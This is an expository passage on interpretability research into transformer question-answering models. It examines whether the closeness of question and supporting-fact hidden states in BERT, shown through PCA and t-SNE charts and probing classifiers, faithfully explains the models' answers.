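# How transformer question-answering models match questions to supporting facts, and whether the matching explains their answers

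## The task, the model's internal vectors, and what an explanation must do

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by marking a span of words in an accompanying text, called the context. Since 2018 the usual tool has been the transformer, a neural network that turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, examined these vectors in BERT, a transformer from Google, and reported that in some layers the vectors of the question's words lie close to those of the sentences that contain the answer. They proposed that people could use this closeness to tell which parts of the context had mattered for the model's answer.

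One of their examples is short enough to use throughout. The question is "What is Emily afraid of?" and the answer is "cats". The context has eight short sentences. Four give the species of a named individual (Gertrude and Jessica are mice, Emily and Winona are wolves), and the other four state which animal a species fears. Answering the question requires both "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats". Matching words is not enough, because the only sentence containing "Emily" lacks the answer, and the sentence with the answer shares only "afraid of" with the question, as do three other sentences.

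Sentences like these two are supporting facts: human annotators or the rules of a dataset mark them as needed for the answer.

### Who marks the supporting facts

The 2019 study used three datasets, and each gets its labels in a different way.

For SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight the shortest stretch of the paragraph that answers each one. This produced 107,785 questions with answers. The workers weren't asked to mark supporting facts, so van Aken and colleagues counted the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact. This usually does no harm, but it can miss part of the support when a question involves more than one sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 questions by hand and found that 13.6% did, sometimes only to resolve a pronoun.

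HotpotQA is a dataset of questions meant to require more than one paragraph to answer. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time and asked them to write a question that needs both and to identify the sentences that determine the answer. This produced 112,779 valid examples. In the "distractor" version, a model receives the two paragraphs shuffled among eight others, which a search program retrieved using the question as its query, so the irrelevant paragraphs also tend to share words with the question. The researchers set aside 18,089 examples, most of which they judged answerable from a single paragraph, and kept them for training.

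bAbI is artificial from end to end. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, wrote a simulation of characters, places and objects and generated 20 kinds of toy problem from it, with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Emily's question belongs to task 15, "basic deduction". Each training question comes with the set of statements relevant to its answer, so the labels do not rest on a crowd worker's judgement.

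Some bAbI answers never occur in the story, so for the span-marking version of the task in their 2019 study, van Aken and colleagues appended every possible answer to the end of the context. The word "cats" therefore also appears in that list, outside any sentence, and a model could in principle mark that copy. In their other version, the model picked from a fixed set of answers.

All of these labels record how a person or a program gets from the text to the answer, and none of them comes from looking inside a model.

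### One token on its way through BERT

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) packs the question and context into a single sequence, with one special marker at the front and another between the two parts. Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for the part it belongs to (question or context), and one for its position. If "Emily" appears in both the question and the context, the two occurrences therefore have the same token vector but different part and position vectors.

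Then come the layers, 12 in the smaller version of BERT, where vectors have 768 numbers, and 24 in the larger, where they have 1,024. The design of a layer goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. First, attention computes a weighted mix of information from the whole sequence and adds it to Emily's vector; the attention weight of another token is the share that this token gets in the mix. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own weights. Next, a feed-forward step reworks the vector without reference to any other position. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, in a sequence of $n$ tokens:

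$$u_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}_i(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_n^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(u_i + \mathrm{FeedForward}(u_i)\big)$$

LayerNorm rescales the result to keep the numbers in a steady range. The vector $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state after layer $\ell$. The 2019 study looked at these hidden states.

In the equations, each step adds to the old vector rather than replacing it, so traces of the original word and its position can survive through many layers. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so if the hidden state of "Emily" in the question comes to contain information about cats, attention moved it there.

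After the last layer the model has to commit to a span. During fine-tuning, the further training that fits BERT to a particular task, it learns a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. With $T_i$ for the final hidden state of context token $i$, the probability that the answer starts there is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S\cdot T_j}}$$

and $E$ gives the end of the answer in the same way. The model returns the span from $i$ to $j$, with $j$ no earlier than $i$, for which $S\cdot T_i + E\cdot T_j$ is highest. For a one-token answer such as "cats", $i$ and $j$ coincide.

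The sum in this formula runs only over the words of the context. The final vector for the question's "Emily" gets no score and isn't used to compute any other word's score, and the last step doesn't compare question vectors with context vectors. Anything the question contributes must therefore already be in the hidden states of the context tokens.

### Models that read from left to right

In BERT, each token can attend to every other token, before or after it. Most language models in wide use today are instead "decoder-only". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these models as producing text one token at a time, with a mask that sets the attention weight of all later positions to zero. A token's hidden state therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it.

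Causal attention limits how a model can match a question to its supporting facts. If the context comes before the question, the sentence "Wolves are afraid of cats" has the same hidden states whatever the question is, so only the question's vectors can move towards those of the facts. If the question comes first, its vectors are the same for every context that might follow. In BERT, which attends in both directions, both sets of vectors can move.

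Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT on the same data as a bidirectional one. On SQuAD, the left-to-right model reached an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) of 77.8, compared with 87.9 for the bidirectional model. A left-to-right model is poorly suited to scoring each context token as a possible start or end of the answer, because the token's hidden state contains no information about the words to its right. Current models mostly write their answers out instead, starting from a position after both the question and the context.

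Even so, prompt order strongly affects the accuracy of decoder-only models. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 of them multiple-choice reading questions from four datasets. Accuracy averaged 69.3% with the context before the question and options, but 54.5% with the context last, hardly better than with no context. To check that the causal mask was responsible, they kept the better order and blocked attention from the options to the context, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. BERT and its relatives showed no gap, but this may mean little, since an appendix likens them to small models that scored near chance, and a model that guesses would score about the same in either order. Flan-T5, which processes the whole prompt in both directions before it answers, had a gap of only 2.3 points.

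The effect also appeared when ten of the models wrote free-form answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a later edition of SQuAD. The question's tokens can gather information from the facts only when the context comes first, so the result suggests that the useful information in these models flows from the facts to the question.

A crude remedy is to send the prompt twice, so that each token in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models and found significant gains in 47 of 70 pairings of model and test, with no significant losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. When the models reasoned step by step first, most of the benefit disappeared. *PARTREP* (2026) keeps most of the gain while repeating only the least predictable tokens.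 Anyone who measures closeness in such a set-up has to say which copy of the fact sentence they measured, because only the second copy's hidden states can draw on the question.

### Measuring how close two vectors are

The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

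Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine similarity of 1. BERT's answer scores are dot products, which do depend on length, so two hidden states with a cosine similarity of 1 can still receive different scores as the start of an answer.

A question and a fact each have several tokens, so comparing them also requires choosing how to combine the token pairs. One option is to average each side's vectors before comparing them. Another is to use the most similar pair of tokens. The second option looks risky for Emily's question because four sentences contain "afraid" and a fifth contains "Emily", so shared words alone could make five of the eight sentences look close.

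Van Aken and colleagues acknowledge that positions in these vector spaces have no built-in meaning, so their study makes the reasonable working assumption that distance indicates a semantic relation. *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020) presents a web tool that relies on the same assumption.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about how a model reached its answer. Suppose the model answers "cats", and a tool explains this by highlighting "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats". "Wolves are afraid of cats" is also the first sentence of the context, so a model that always returns the last word of the first sentence would answer "cats" too, and the tool's explanation would be wrong for that model.

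Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it reports what the model's answer in fact depended on. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the forecast.

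An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The tool would help people make better decisions, because highlighted words look more convincing than highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

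Two of their guidelines apply to question-fact matching. The first is that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's judgement of the explanation, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need one. The second is that tests should not rely on correct answers or labels that people supplied, because those reflect what the model ought to do. The second guideline rules out the obvious test of checking whether the matched sentences are the labelled supporting facts. High agreement would show that the matching looks right to people, but a model that reaches its answers in a flawed way could also pass.

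Erasure, a form of ablation, might work instead. It removes the sentences that an explanation ranks highest to see whether the answer changes, or the lowest-ranked ones to see whether it stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that scores for separate parts of the input make sense only if the parts contribute independently. In Emily's case they do not for any model that really makes the deduction, because "Emily is a wolf" doesn't support the answer without the other fact. This is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, judged for a given model, task or range of inputs. No explanation short of the full computation will be faithful everywhere, and a single counterexample is always easy to find.

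### Three claims that are easy to run together

van Aken and colleagues go from a picture of vectors to a statement about which facts a model "considered important". Between the two lie three distinct claims:

- The geometric claim: in some layers, the hidden states of question tokens lie closer to those of supporting-fact tokens than to those of the rest of the context.
- The causal claim: the model uses this closeness, so that pulling the vectors apart, with everything else left alone, would change its answers.
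- The explanatory claim: the closeness tells a reader which facts the answer depended on.

Even if the geometric claim holds in BERT's last layer, the causal claim fails there, because no answer score uses the question's final hidden states. Moving those states closer to the supporting facts or further away would not change the output. In earlier layers, closeness could have an effect because attention in the next layer uses the hidden states, but whether it does has to be tested. Attention compares learned transformations of the vectors, and two vectors that are close before the transformation need not be close after it. The closeness might also be a by-product of shared words like "afraid".

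Even if the matching causally affects the model's answers, it does not follow that the matching explains them. For example, a model's question tokens could move close to all four sentences about fear, and this closeness could mark the last word of each as a candidate answer. Disturbing the closeness would make the answers go wrong, so the model does use it. But the model could choose among the four candidates elsewhere, perhaps through attention between "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats" that never passes through the question. A reader who trusted the closeness would then list three irrelevant sentences and miss "Emily is a wolf", one of the two that mattered. Also, after a few layers the hidden state at the word "cats" can contain information from any other sentence, so closeness to that position need not mean that the model relies on the sentence containing the word.

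The explanatory claim could be true even if the causal claim is false. The question's tokens might gather information from the same sentences as the answer does, as a side effect that no later step uses. Closeness would then have no effect on the answer but would still be a good indicator of which facts the model relied on, as a thermometer indicates a fever without causing it. So an experiment showing that closeness has no effect would not by itself rule out using it as an explanation. A poor match, over many questions, between the closest facts and the facts whose removal changes the answer would rule it out. That comparison has to include the questions the model gets wrong, where the labelled supporting facts are no guide to what the model relied on.

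## Pictures of hidden states: question words beside the relevant sentence

The first evidence for the geometric claim came from plots of hidden states. In 2019, van Aken and colleagues drew BERT's hidden state for each token in a question and its context as a point on a two-dimensional chart. They made one chart per layer and looked at which points were close together.

### Drawing the charts

The researchers first fine-tuned BERT separately for each dataset, keeping whichever version scored best during training. The SQuAD model scored 87.9 out of 100 and the bAbI model 93.4. HotpotQA's contexts exceeded BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the researchers cut the distracting text by a factor of 2.7, but the model scored only 56.8. It reached 80.4 in an easier version whose context consisted of the supporting facts alone. A chart from that version can't show that question tokens match supporting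 facts more closely than other text, because the context contains no other text.

Next, they picked questions at random from each test set, including some that the model got wrong, and saved every token's hidden state after every layer. For a 12-layer model and a 50-token input, this gives 600 vectors of 768 numbers each.

To draw such vectors on a page, they used principal component analysis (PCA). Think of one layer's hidden states as a cloud of points in 768 dimensions. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are these two directions, each of length 1, and $\bar h$ is the average of the hidden states, the dot for token $i$ goes at

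$$p_i = \big(v_1\cdot(h_i-\bar h),\; v_2\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)$$

The chart ignores the other 766 directions. Ignoring directions can shrink the straight-line distance between two points but can never stretch it:

$$\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert \le \lVert h_i-h_j\rVert$$

Vectors whose dots are far apart on a PCA chart really are far apart, but vectors whose dots are side by side may still differ a great deal in the directions that the chart leaves out. Question-fact matching is a claim about closeness, so nearby dots alone don't establish it. The problem is smaller if the first two directions capture most of the spread, but van Aken and colleagues don't report that share.

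As a check, van Aken and colleagues ran k-means on the full vectors to sort them into $k$ groups. The method starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. The groups corresponded to the clusters on the charts, which is some reassurance, since k-means uses all 768 numbers. However, they set $k$ for each layer according to the number of clusters they had already seen on the PCA chart, and k-means returns $k$ groups even from a shapeless cloud. It also uses squared distances, so the directions with the most spread, which PCA picks out, affect its groups the most. They give no figure for how well the two methods agreed.

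They also tried flattening the vectors with t-SNE and independent component analysis, but chose PCA because it gave the most distinct clusters. This is a sensible way to choose an illustration, but it makes the distinctness of the clusters weak evidence that they are real.

Finally, they marked each dot by its token's role (question, supporting fact, answer or other context) and circled the prominent clusters.

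### Four phases

Van Aken and colleagues describe four phases, which they saw in all three datasets, and illustrate them with two questions. One is the question about Emily. The other, from SQuAD, is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", and its answer is "detention". The first sentence of the context lists the UK and Ireland among the countries where detention is one of the most common school punishments, and the rest describes what pupils do in detention. Word matching helps a lot in finding the relevant sentence, because the first sentence shares "common", "UK" and "Ireland" with the question and also contains "punishments".

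In the early layers, tokens cluster by topic. The chart for the second layer has one group of words about school and another about countries. Van Aken and colleagues compare this phase to Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

In the middle layers, the clusters depend more on what each text says. "Detention" and "schools" are now grouped with the countries that use the punishment. In the Emily example, "Emily" is grouped with "wolf" and "wolves".

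In the third phase, question-fact matching, the question's tokens occupy the same area as those of the supporting facts. In some examples, this happened in lower layers, but the classifiers that van Aken and colleagues trained on the hidden states recognised supporting facts best in the higher layers.

In the last layers, most of these clusters break up, and the answer token sits apart from the rest, sometimes along with other candidates. This is expected because BERT scores each candidate token using only its final hidden state, so the answer's hidden state must differ from the others. PCA is well suited to showing this separation, since tokens that are far apart on the chart also have vectors that are far apart.

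Van Aken and colleagues base their proposal for explaining answers on the third phase. They write that the vectors "enable us to tell which facts a model considered important".

Van Aken and colleagues note that the question matches only a subset of the supporting facts, and they call that subset decisive for the answer. This is hard to accept given their own chart for Emily's question. The question's tokens are close to "Wolves are afraid of cats" but not to "Emily is a wolf", and the deduction needs both facts.

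The second phase may already have dealt with the missing fact. If the representation of "Emily" in the question by then included the fact that she is a wolf, the question would in effect be what wolves fear, and a single sentence would answer it. This would also explain why the question appeared beside that sentence when three others contain "afraid of". The charts don't test this explanation, though. To recover both facts, a user would also have to combine clusters from two different layers and know which ones to use.

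The question may lie near the decisive sentence partly because the two are next to each other in BERT's input. In both of these examples, the decisive sentence is the first one in the context, so it comes right after the question. Van Aken and colleagues also charted layer 7 for a SQuAD example with the tokens coloured by sentence. The tokens still clustered by sentence, which they attribute to the lasting effect of BERT's position vectors. The vectors that mark a token as question or context should push the question and the decisive sentence apart, and a chart can't show which effect is stronger. Moving the decisive sentence to the end of the context and redrawing the chart would help to settle this, but van Aken and colleagues report no such test.

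They also don't report how many questions they looked at or how many showed the phases. They don't give the average distance between a question and its supporting facts, or compare it with the distance to the other sentences.

### When the model gets it wrong

Charts of wrong answers are more informative in one respect, because in those cases the sentence the model relied on can differ from the labelled supporting fact.

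In one SQuAD example, the model wrongly answered "lectures". The chart shows the question's tokens beside the sentence containing "lectures", while the tokens of the labelled supporting fact do not stand out. This is what we would expect if closeness reveals what the model relied on. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that the model went wrong because it matched the question to the wrong sentence in the early layers. This is only one example, and although the match appearing before the answer suggests that it influenced the answer, the model could have favoured "lectures" for some other reason, with the sentence moving closer to the question as a side effect.

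Other wrong answers don't go through these phases. When the model has little confidence, as is often the case when its answer is far from the right one, most tokens stay in a single cluster, or the topic clusters of the first phase persist into the late layers. The model still returns an answer, so it can produce one without any visible matching. The chart doesn't show where these answers came from, even though they most need explaining.

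The clusters might be more useful as a sign of confidence. *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers* (2020) reports that the tokens of the model's chosen answer lie closer together when the answer is correct. In its layer-by-layer PCA and t-SNE charts, the question and the answer each cluster separately from the context. The paper presents this as agreeing with van Aken and colleagues, but they found the question among the supporting facts, which is hard to reconcile with a question that sits apart from the whole context.

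### The same chart for GPT-2

Van Aken and colleagues also tried the small version of GPT-2, a left-to-right model from OpenAI. In most layers, PCA put the first token of the input in one cluster and all the other tokens in another. They then redrew the charts without the first token.

Later work explains the odd result. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documents extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions of certain tokens' hidden states, very often the first token's. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that such values dominate a middle layer of GPT-2, where a single direction accounts for 97% of the spread, so a PCA chart of all the tokens would show little else.

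Leaving out the first token doesn't always fix this. In Llama-3.1-8B it cut the share of the leading direction from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. In some models the large values also occur at punctuation marks or at words such as "and" and "of". A chart made by repeating the 2019 procedure on a newer model could therefore mainly show where the full stops are. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) leaves out the first token in its PCA charts of GPT-2 and LLaMa. It also scales every vector to length 1, because the longer vectors of the later layers would otherwise dominate the charts.

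With the first token removed, the chart of GPT-2's last layer for Emily's question showed the question and the supporting fact separate from the rest. A sentence irrelevant to the answer, "Sheep are afraid of wolves", was also separate. The answer "cats" stayed with its sentence, whereas in BERT it stood alone. Van Aken and colleagues took this as a sign that their analysis extends to other transformers.

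The extra sentence makes it harder to use the chart as an explanation. GPT-2 scored 99.9 on bAbI, so it had little trouble telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones, yet the chart groups a relevant sentence with an irrelevant one. Van Aken and colleagues point out that the two are similar in meaning, but they are also the first two sentences of the context. The caption mentions only one supporting fact, presumably "Wolves are afraid of cats". If so, the separated group is the question and the two sentences right after it, at the start of the input, and position alone could produce this grouping.

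Van Aken and colleagues describe BERT as matching question tokens to the relevant context. GPT-2 can't have done this, because it processes text from left to right and the question came first, so only the context tokens' hidden states could have shifted toward those of the question.

### VisBERT

In 2020 van Aken and colleagues turned the procedure into VisBERT, a web tool. The user chooses or types a question, sees the model's answer, and moves a slider to step through charts of the layers. Users could try their own examples, including contexts with added distracting sentences, which partly addressed the complaint about the small number of examples.

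The tool fits PCA separately for each question and layer, so it can handle new inputs immediately, but the axes change from chart to chart. If a dot jumps when the user moves the slider, the vector may have changed, or only the axes may have. Distances can therefore be compared only within one chart, and even there, two dots can be close even if their vectors are not.

The VisBERT paper places matching in the third quarter of the layers, a more definite location than the 2019 paper gives. In a 12-layer model numbered from 0, this means layers 6 to 8. However, its printed chart, for a SQuAD question, comes from layer 10. In that chart, the question's tokens are grouped with those of the supporting fact while the answer has already separated, so the third and fourth phases overlap at least in this example.

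The paper also reports that questions requiring several steps produce a cluster for each step. For Emily's question, one cluster would presumably hold "Emily is a wolf" and another "Wolves are afraid of cats". That would remove the main objection to reading the charts as explanations. But the paper has no chart of such a question and doesn't say how often the pattern appears. The 2019 chart for Emily's question had only one matched fact.

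Two features of the tool could lead users to see what they expect. The tool shows an estimate beside each chart of which of the four phases the layer belongs to. And if a user enters a question and its correct answer, the tool colours the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact. For a question like Emily's, it would colour "Emily is a wolf" as irrelevant context, so nothing would prompt the user to notice whether that sentence had moved.

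### A different picture from t-SNE

*Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (Ramnath, Nema and colleagues, 2020) includes charts of the same kind of model, a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, and a gradient-based study of which words matter at each layer. Its one example is a question about how many Super Bowl appearances the Broncos have made, and the answer is "eight".

In layer 0, similar words sit together, as in the first of van Aken and colleagues' phases. By layer 4, words from the question, answer and passage are mixed together. In layer 9, the answer has separated from most other words, and in later layers the question words have moved away from the answer and the words around it. Ramnath and colleagues couldn't explain this last change.

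The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ramnath and colleagues print charts only for layers 0, 4, 9 and 11, which skips the third quarter of the layers, where the VisBERT paper places the matching. The clusters might already have been dissolving by layer 9, but that wouldn't explain the VisBERT paper's chart of layer 10, where the question and supporting fact are still together. The papers also use different examples and define "supporting" differently. Ramnath and colleagues use the term for words within five places of the answer, whereas the VisBERT paper uses it for whole sentences. With only one question from each paper, we can't tell which pattern is more common.

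The charts also come from different methods. Ramnath and colleagues used t-SNE, which tries to preserve each point's neighbours instead of the overall spread. For each pair of points it computes how strongly point $i$ counts point $j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. t-SNE averages each pair's scores in the two directions to get $p_{ij}$ and computes corresponding scores $q_{ij}$ from the dots on the chart. It then moves the dots to minimize the mismatch $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

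If the original vectors form well-separated clusters, t-SNE provably shows them. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that we can't infer from the chart how strongly the data is clustered. Any t-SNE chart with clear clusters could equally have come from data in which the clusters barely exist.

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in t-SNE's formula by the same factor, which cancels. Squared distances of 1 and 2 therefore give the same chart as squared distances of 101 and 102, even though one neighbour is clearly nearer in the first case and the two are almost equally far away in the second. So the width of the gap between question words and supporting words on a t-SNE chart is a poor guide to how far apart their hidden states are.

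The order of the neighbours is the same in both cases, and question-fact matching depends only on order, since it requires supporting facts to be nearer to the question than other sentences are. But t-SNE can get the order wrong too. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof by Snoeck and others that any method for drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions, including PCA, misrepresents neighbours for almost all inputs. Bergam and colleagues also found that adding a single well-placed point can erase a clear pair of clusters from a t-SNE chart.

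In the Super Bowl example, the passage contains the number "four" as well as "eight", and the charts show the two very close together in all 12 layers. The model still answered "eight", and Ramnath and colleagues couldn't find the layer where it told them apart. Either the vectors differ in a way that the charts don't show, or a small difference between close vectors is enough for the model to distinguish them. In both cases, a token's position on the charts is a poor guide to how the model uses it.

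### Large differences and important ones

PCA selects directions by how much the vectors vary along them, but a model can depend on information that causes very little variation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two independent features of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for more than half of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%. On a chart of the leading PCA directions, the points split neatly by the simple feature, and the complicated one had no clear effect.

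*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, includes a more direct test. When the researchers kept only the first two PCA directions of the hidden vector, the network's output was still perfect for the simple feature but no better than chance for the complicated one. The network needed at least four directions to beat chance on the complicated feature. The test used small networks on artificial tasks, not BERT. Still, for Emily's question, topic and position could plausibly be the simple information, and the link between "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats" the complicated information. If so, a fact's absence from a two-dimensional chart does not show that the model ignored it.

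The test of discarding directions could also be run on question-answering models, by replacing the hidden states with their flattened versions and checking whether the answers stay the same. Even if they do, a chart that captures how a model answers ordinary SQuAD questions could still mislead about unusual ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets and then simplified the vectors that determine the second layer's attention weights. When these vectors were reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On patterns absent from the training data, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified version often gave different predictions. Replacing each vector with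 the centre of its k-means cluster had the same weakness.

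## Classifiers trained on hidden states to detect supporting facts

Each chart covers only one question, so van Aken and colleagues also trained probes to test whole datasets. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input and predict some property of the text. If a probe can pick out the supporting facts from the hidden states of layer 8 alone, those states contain information about which sentences matter.

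### How the probe works

For one sentence $s$ of the context, the researchers collect the hidden states of its tokens after layer $\ell$ and pool them into a single vector. A two-layer neural network (MLP) turns this vector into a probability that the sentence is a supporting fact:

$$\hat y_s^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{pool}\{h_i^{(\ell)} : i \in s\}\big)$$

For Emily's question, the probe should label two of the eight sentences as supporting facts. The researchers built a separate probing task for each dataset, leaving out SQuAD questions whose context is a single sentence. They probed every layer, then repeated this on BERT without fine-tuning.

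A good probe score supports only the claim that the hidden states of a relevant sentence differ from those of an irrelevant one in a way the probe can detect. This is weaker than the claim that the fact's vectors lie close to the question's, because attention could have added some mark of relevance to the fact's vectors in a direction unrelated to where the question's vectors lie. The paper describes the pooling only in general terms, so the probe's input may also include the question's tokens, but even then the probe could use them without the two sets of vectors being close.

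### Scores by layer

Van Aken and colleagues probed the 12-layer BERT on SQuAD and bAbI, where the probe's score rises through the layers and is best near the end. They used the 24-layer BERT on HotpotQA, where the fine-tuned model's score stays close to that of the model without fine-tuning and is never high. In the first five layers, the HotpotQA probe predicts only the more common class, "irrelevant". Van Aken and colleagues note in a footnote that this gives decent accuracy without solving the task.

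Suppose 8 sentences in 10 are irrelevant and a probe calls all 10 irrelevant. Its accuracy is 80%. The F1 score of a class combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's picks that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the class that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose 80% of sentences are irrelevant and a probe labels every sentence "irrelevant". For that class, precision is 0.8 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.89. F1 for "supporting" is 0 because the probe detects no supporting facts. The macro-averaged F1 is the mean of the two, about 0.44. Flipping a coin for each sentence would give about 0.45. Van Aken and colleagues plot macro-averaged F1, so a curve that starts somewhat below 0.5 starts at about the score of a probe that can't tell supporting facts from irrelevant sentences.

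BERT's own scores follow the same pattern. It beat an older model by 10.7 points on SQuAD and by 51.4 on bAbI, but on HotpotQA with distractors it scored 56.8 against a baseline of 66.0. The HotpotQA comparison is rough, because van Aken and colleagues trimmed the contexts and dropped the yes/no questions. They conclude that BERT does badly on HotpotQA because it can't identify the right facts. The stronger evidence for this is that BERT scored much higher when the context held only the supporting facts.

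That is plausible, though shortening the context also removes wrong candidate answers. The model still answered many questions correctly, with a score of 56.8, so either it answered them without separating the supporting facts from the rest, or it had information that the probe did not detect.

The late peak on SQuAD is also hard to interpret. The supporting fact there is the sentence containing the answer, and the answer token is separated from the other tokens in the last layers, so the probe could recognize the sentence from that token. The VisBERT paper places question-fact matching in earlier layers than those where the probe performs best, so the probe may partly be detecting answer extraction. Separately scoring supporting facts that don't contain the answer, such as "Emily is a wolf", would help distinguish the two.

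### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe is also a trained model. With enough capacity and examples, it might learn to predict the labels from information about the original words that remains in the hidden states, even if BERT did not distinguish relevant sentences.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this by training the same kind of probe on both the real task and a control task. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so the probe can do well only by memorizing each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

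"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes that predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, and adding a second hidden layer didn't help. Shrinking the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The supporting-fact probe also uses a network with a hidden layer.

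Van Aken and colleagues ran no control task, but their comparison with BERT before fine-tuning partly tests whether the probe learned the task itself. If it had, it would score equally well on both models. They report that the two models are harder to distinguish on HotpotQA than on the other datasets, so for SQuAD and bAbI at least part of the score must come from changes fine-tuning made to the hidden states.

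Randomly labeling words would be a poor control for supporting facts, because the same sentence can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. A probe is more likely to rely on the sentence's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts random-label controls to a case where position matters. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run of the model will recover the answer. States from early in the chain recover it more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5. The shuffled control would also work for supporting facts, with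 labels shuffled among sentences at the same position in different contexts.

A supporting-fact probe could also take a shortcut by relying on the words a sentence shares with the question. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, compares its probes with classifiers that use only the text. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 scored 94.0% and the text classifiers 83% to 86%, so the text alone was enough to reach most of the probe's score. On requests with misleading wording, the probe scored 60.5% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. Van Aken and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline for the supporting-fact probe, a classifier that counts the words each sentence shares with the question.

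*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) subtracts from the hidden states whatever a linear model can predict from surface features, such as the number of answer options, and then probes what is left. For supporting facts, the surface features would be position, length and word overlap.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Hidden states contain a good deal of information about which word they belong to, and a probe can use it to recover a label fixed for each word. A high control score may therefore reflect information in the hidden states as well as the power of the probe.

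### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Even a perfectly controlled probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this directly by deleting the information and checking whether the model performed worse on its task.

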